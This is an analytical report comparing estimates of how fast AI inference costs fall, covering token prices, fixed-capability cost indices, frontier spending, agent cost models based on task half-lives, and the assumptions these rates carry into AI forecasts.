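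The price per token can rise while the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives an example from FrontierMath. A score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025, but only 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The cost of reaching that score fell about threefold. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, GPT-5.2 must have cost nearly three times as much per token.

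Different forecasts need different quantities. An AI company's revenue depends on the price per token and the number of tokens it sells. The date when a small firm can afford a capability that only rich firms can afford today depends on the fixed-capability price. The cost of the first AI to do a particular job depends on frontier spending.

### Did token prices rise in 2026?

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares the price of GPT-3, $60 per million tokens in June 2020, with that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.10 in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, or about 3.9-fold a year, but it compares the best model of 2020 with a budget model of 2025. The median price of models on sale fell at about the same rate, from roughly $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But a median can fall because sellers add small, cheap models, even if no seller cuts prices.

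Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, also followed the prices of individual models, using 21,024 list prices, most of them from archived web pages. Between January 2025 and July 2026, a given model's price fell by only about 7% a year, while the average price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7% a year. Providers seldom change a model's price much and instead release a better model at a similar price.

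From January to July 2026, there was no general rise in prices, and the prices of existing models hardly moved. The investor Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, reports that most flagship prices at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been rising, and that the price of Google's Gemini flagship went from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Those increases took several years, so they are weak evidence about 2026 alone. Among cheaper models, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% that summer. In September, the headline of Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) in Fortune said that tokens were getting cheaper. Tunguz and the headline can both be right, because he describes flagships and the headline could be about the rest of the market.

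### How fast a given score gets cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the fixed-capability price. They took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price on offer at the time, for dates from April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark they then fitted

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ ln[s / (1 − s)] + β₂ t

where s is the score and t is the date in years. Since β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had dominated.

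| Benchmark | Yearly fall, undominated models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME (school mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the software result is compatible with no fall in price. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the three results as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

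Some of the fall in prices comes from cheaper hardware and some from competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the estimate uses open-weight models, which any provider can run and which should therefore sell at close to cost. Their prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Dividing by 1.43 for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2 and 3.3, hence the claim that algorithms contribute about threefold a year. The 1.43 assumes that hardware costs fall 30% a year, but the title of the cited source refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which would give about 3.5 and 3.6. The choice of models matters more. Across all open-weight models with GPQA Diamond scores, including dominated ones, the price fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware adjustment alone.

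Epoch AI's latest estimate is higher. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Roodman tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it had fallen 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, since 2023. The yearly fall was 7- to 10-fold on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics, according to a summary by Roodman and Bye, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026).

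Their opening example shows a much faster fall than the average. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. That is a 725-fold fall, whereas a rate of 13-fold a year would give about 47-fold over 18 months. One seller's pricing decision can also change such a figure substantially, since an 80% price cut is a fivefold fall.

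How fast the cost of reaching a score falls depends heavily on how long ago a model first reached it. Roodman and Bye report that the cost falls 75-fold a year at first, but two years later only 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and found a similar pattern, with the price falling 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. At Roodman and Bye's initial rate, a hundredfold fall would take 13 months, compared with three years at the later rate.

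Most of these benchmarks consist of single questions, but *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports results for agents on 690 office tasks. The best agent in 2024 used GPT-4 and completed 43% of the tasks. By 2026, the open model Qwen3.5 did better at about a hundredth of the cost. That is about a tenfold fall in cost per year, although it is based on one comparison between two models.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score can fall without the typical answer getting cheaper. *Razavi-Bench* (2026) tests models on 150 questions about analog circuits, and the cost of reaching a given score on it has fallen sharply. But on questions that models got fully right both before 2026 and since July 2026, the median cost of a correct answer fell only from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents. On any one question, the cost of a correct answer rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. The large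 savings go to buyers who keep switching to the cheapest model that is good enough.

### A much slower index

Zhu also built an index that adjusts for quality, as statisticians do for computers. It combines 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability figure θ for each model and then fits

ln(price per token) = α + βθ + δₜ

where δₜ is an effect for each month. The change in δₜ is the change in the price of a model of constant capability. It fell by 0.51 a year in logs, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. Since e^0.51 is 1.67, this is a 1.67-fold fall, or about 40% a year.

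The whole decline came from better models entering the market at similar prices, and it happened in steps. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall.

The size of the decline also depends on the benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks used to link models on the capability scale showed signs that some models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but lowered the rate to between 0.34 and 0.38. The index depends on how far apart the models are, which can change even when their ranking doesn't.

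Zhu did not establish that the price per completed task fell, since every interval includes zero. The results don't show that the price stayed the same either. The token counts all date from July or August 2026, and the study applies them to every earlier month, so it can't detect changes in the number of tokens a model uses.

### Why the estimates differ

One source of error in these forecasts is the use of price per token, which can overstate or understate the fall in the cost of a task. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, including 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Gundlach and colleagues argue that such figures are too high for recent models, because reasoning models write many more tokens per question. The FrontierMath example shows the opposite error, because the price per token rose but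 the model needed far fewer tokens.

The estimates also depend on which models are included. Gundlach's and Epoch AI's main estimates follow the cheapest models at each level, while Zhu's index averages over all models on sale, including those that hardly anyone buys. Among 56 models with usage records for 2025, a simpler version of Zhu's index fell about sevenfold a year, and more than 21-fold when weighted by use. But following only cheap models doesn't eliminate the difference between the estimates. In Zhu's data, the lowest price fell only 1.6-fold a year among models above the January 2025 median capability, and 2.3-fold among those above that month's top-quarter threshold.

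The estimates also cover different periods. Epoch AI's goes back to 2023, when Gundlach and colleagues think prices may have fallen unusually fast. Zhu's begins in 2025 and includes seven months without a price decline.

These rates lead to very different forecasts. If costs fall at a constant rate, the time for a hundredfold fall is ln(100) divided by the yearly fall in the natural log of cost.

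| What the rate measures | Yearly fall | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score (Roodman) | 13-fold | 1.8 |
| Same, upper figure from Gundlach and colleagues | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| Same, lower figure from Gundlach and colleagues | 5-fold | 2.9 |
| Part due to algorithms, open-weight models on GPQA Diamond | 3.2-fold | 3.9 |
| Price per token at constant quality (Zhu) | 1.67-fold | 9.0 |

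The first and last rows estimate different things, one about tokens and the other about scores, so the last is not a pessimistic version of the first. The last estimate is also very uncertain, with Zhu's interval running from 5 to 42 years.

### Spending at the frontier

While the price of a given score fell, the cost of running the record-holding model rose. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it rose 3- to 18-fold a year across their three benchmarks. In their example of how both can happen, inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next point of accuracy takes a hundred times as much inference, so the record-holder costs ten times as much to run.

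The questions on each benchmark stayed the same, so larger tasks can't explain this rise, although they could with METR's time horizons. The best models came to cost more for the same work. However, the trend rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark in the paper's regressions. The amounts can also be small. Among models that had ever been on the cost-performance frontier, the median cost of a full GPQA Diamond run was 8 cents.

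Higher spending explains some of the improvement in scores. Among undominated models, holding cost constant cut the estimated rate of progress by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by less than a fifth on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster who extends the trend in scores is therefore also assuming that spending will keep rising, and on some benchmarks higher spending accounts for much of the improvement.

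### The half-life model

Cheaper tokens may not help much with long tasks if an agent's chance of success drops quickly as tasks get longer. Ord proposed that this chance halves with each fixed increase in task length. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) turned this into a cost model.

Let h be the half-life, which is the same as the agent's 50% time horizon. On a task that takes a person t hours, the agent succeeds with probability (1/2)^(t/h), so it needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. If an attempt costs a for each hour of human work in the task, and a person costs H an hour, the agent is cheaper when

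a × t × 2^(t/h) < H × t.

The t outside the exponent cancels, so the longest task on which the agent undercuts a person is

t* = h × log₂(H / a).

Stakenborg assumes 80 steps an hour at $0.22 each, which makes a $17.60, with a half-life of 5 hours and a person who costs $150 an hour. The limit is then 15.5 hours. A tenfold price fall adds log₂(10), or 3.3, half-lives, which raises it by 16.6 hours to 32. Doubling the half-life to 10 hours does nearly as well, with a limit of 31 hours. (Stakenborg puts it at 40 to 60 hours, but that doesn't follow from the formula.)

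In METR's latest trend, horizons double every 3.6 months, while a tenfold fall in price takes 12 to 17 months at Gundlach's rates. If the model is right, how long a task agents can do affordably depends more on reliability than on price, as long as more reliable agents don't cost much more per hour. For a task of fixed length, a tenfold fall in price still cuts the cost of using an agent by 90%.

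#### If the failure rate is not constant

The model assumes that an agent is as likely to fail in its tenth hour as in its first. An agent that has understood the task and completed the early steps might fail less often later. One way to allow for this is to replace t/h in the exponent with (t/h)^κ, where κ is less than 1. The success rate in METR's fitted curve falls even more slowly for long tasks. The curve implies an average of 1 + (t/h)^(β/ln 2) attempts, which grows as a power of the task's length rather than exponentially. The table uses illustrative values of 0.7 for κ and 0.6 for β, with the other assumptions unchanged.

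| How success falls with length | Attempts per success, 80-hour task | Longest affordable task | Same, after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 65,536 | 15 hours | 32 hours |
| Failure rate falls during the task | 125 | 25 hours | 71 hours |
| METR's curve | 12 | 51 hours | 838 hours |

All three curves give the agent a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task, but they differ widely for long tasks, where data are scarce. The conclusion that price hardly matters depends on the first row.

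There is also little reason for confidence in the large figures in the last column. At the limit, the agent succeeds only a/H of the time, which is 12% before the price fall and 1.2% after it, when the buyer would have to pick out one good result from about 85 attempts. Stakenborg adds the cost of one review per task, but a buyer who can't test the work automatically has to review every attempt. If review takes nine minutes per hour of task, each attempt costs another $22.50 per task hour. With a constant failure rate, the limit then drops to 9.5 hours. A tenfold fall in token prices raises it to 13.1 hours, and free tokens would raise it only to 13.7.

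#### Checkpoints within a task

The model also assumes that one failure ruins the whole attempt. If the agent can save its work and test each part, it has to repeat only the part that failed. At the base-case prices, a 24-hour task attempted in one piece costs $11,767 per success, compared with $3,600 for a person. Completing it as six four-hour parts would cost about $735 in total, not counting any checks or handoffs.

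Stakenborg finds a much smaller benefit, with the cost falling from 4.3 times a person's to between one and two times. The model's charge of $15 per handoff can't account for the difference, but some of the other problems Stakenborg lists might. An agent that starts in the middle lacks the context of the earlier parts, and work such as designing a system's architecture is hard to split into separate parts. Failed attempts may also have some value, since finishing a job that is 70% done is often faster for a person than starting again.

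### Epoch AI's reply to Ord

Ord has also argued that companies' current use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, creates a lasting cost. According to Ord, this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for every time. More training is a poor substitute for longer outputs. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundred times more inference raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the effect of the extra inference would take 10,000 times more training.

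In its reply, Epoch AI agrees that a new ability may be expensive to use at first, but disputes that it stays expensive. Companies can train smaller models to imitate large ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better software and chips. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these changes together cut the cost of a given ability 5- to 10-fold per year. If the first AI able to copy a complicated web interface charged $50,000, the price after two years would be $2,000 at the slower rate and $500 at the faster one. If costs fell only as fast as Zhu's index, it would be about $18,000.

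The reply also questions the figure of 10,000, because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis and because training methods have probably improved since o1. It concedes that very small models may never make good general agents, and that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than in real use.

Both can be right, because a firm that wants last year's abilities benefits from the falling price, while a firm that always wants the newest ones pays the initial price again each year. If the first agent able to do a job costs R times as much as a person, and its cost falls by a factor of f a year, it becomes competitive after ln(R) / ln(f) years. An agent that starts at 20 times a person's cost takes 1.3 years if its cost falls tenfold a year, 1.9 years if it falls fivefold, and 5.9 years at Zhu's rate. An agent that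 already costs a few percent of a wage, as in the reply based on METR's runs, is competitive from the start.

### What current forecasts assume

Some forecasts use these rates directly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI that speeds up AI research and uses the 3.2-fold figure as its rate of improvement in inference efficiency. The figure's 90% interval is 1.5 to 6.8, so a hundredfold gain could take from 2.4 to 10.7 years. The figure comes from undominated open-weight models on one set of science questions, which is a narrow basis for a forecast about automated research.

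Gundlach and colleagues describe this kind of efficiency as central to models of AI capability growth and cite the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The threefold and 5- to 10-fold rates are not interchangeable in these models, because the higher rate already includes cheaper hardware. A forecaster who combined it with a separate projection for chips would count that improvement twice.

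Other forecasts make their cost assumption by choosing a model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the upper bound as nearly 2 billion, assuming cheap models. That is about 12 times the highest figure for frontier models, but the agents would have only the abilities of cheap models.

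Forecasts also depend on an assumed test budget. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats the inference budget as part of any measurement. A forecast that agents will reach some score by 2028 might therefore be true at $1,000 a task but false at $10. If costs fell tenfold a year, agents would reach the score at $10 two years after reaching it at $1,000. At Zhu's rate, the gap would be nine years. Costa also examined public records for 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of training compute, which a forecast linking the two would need.
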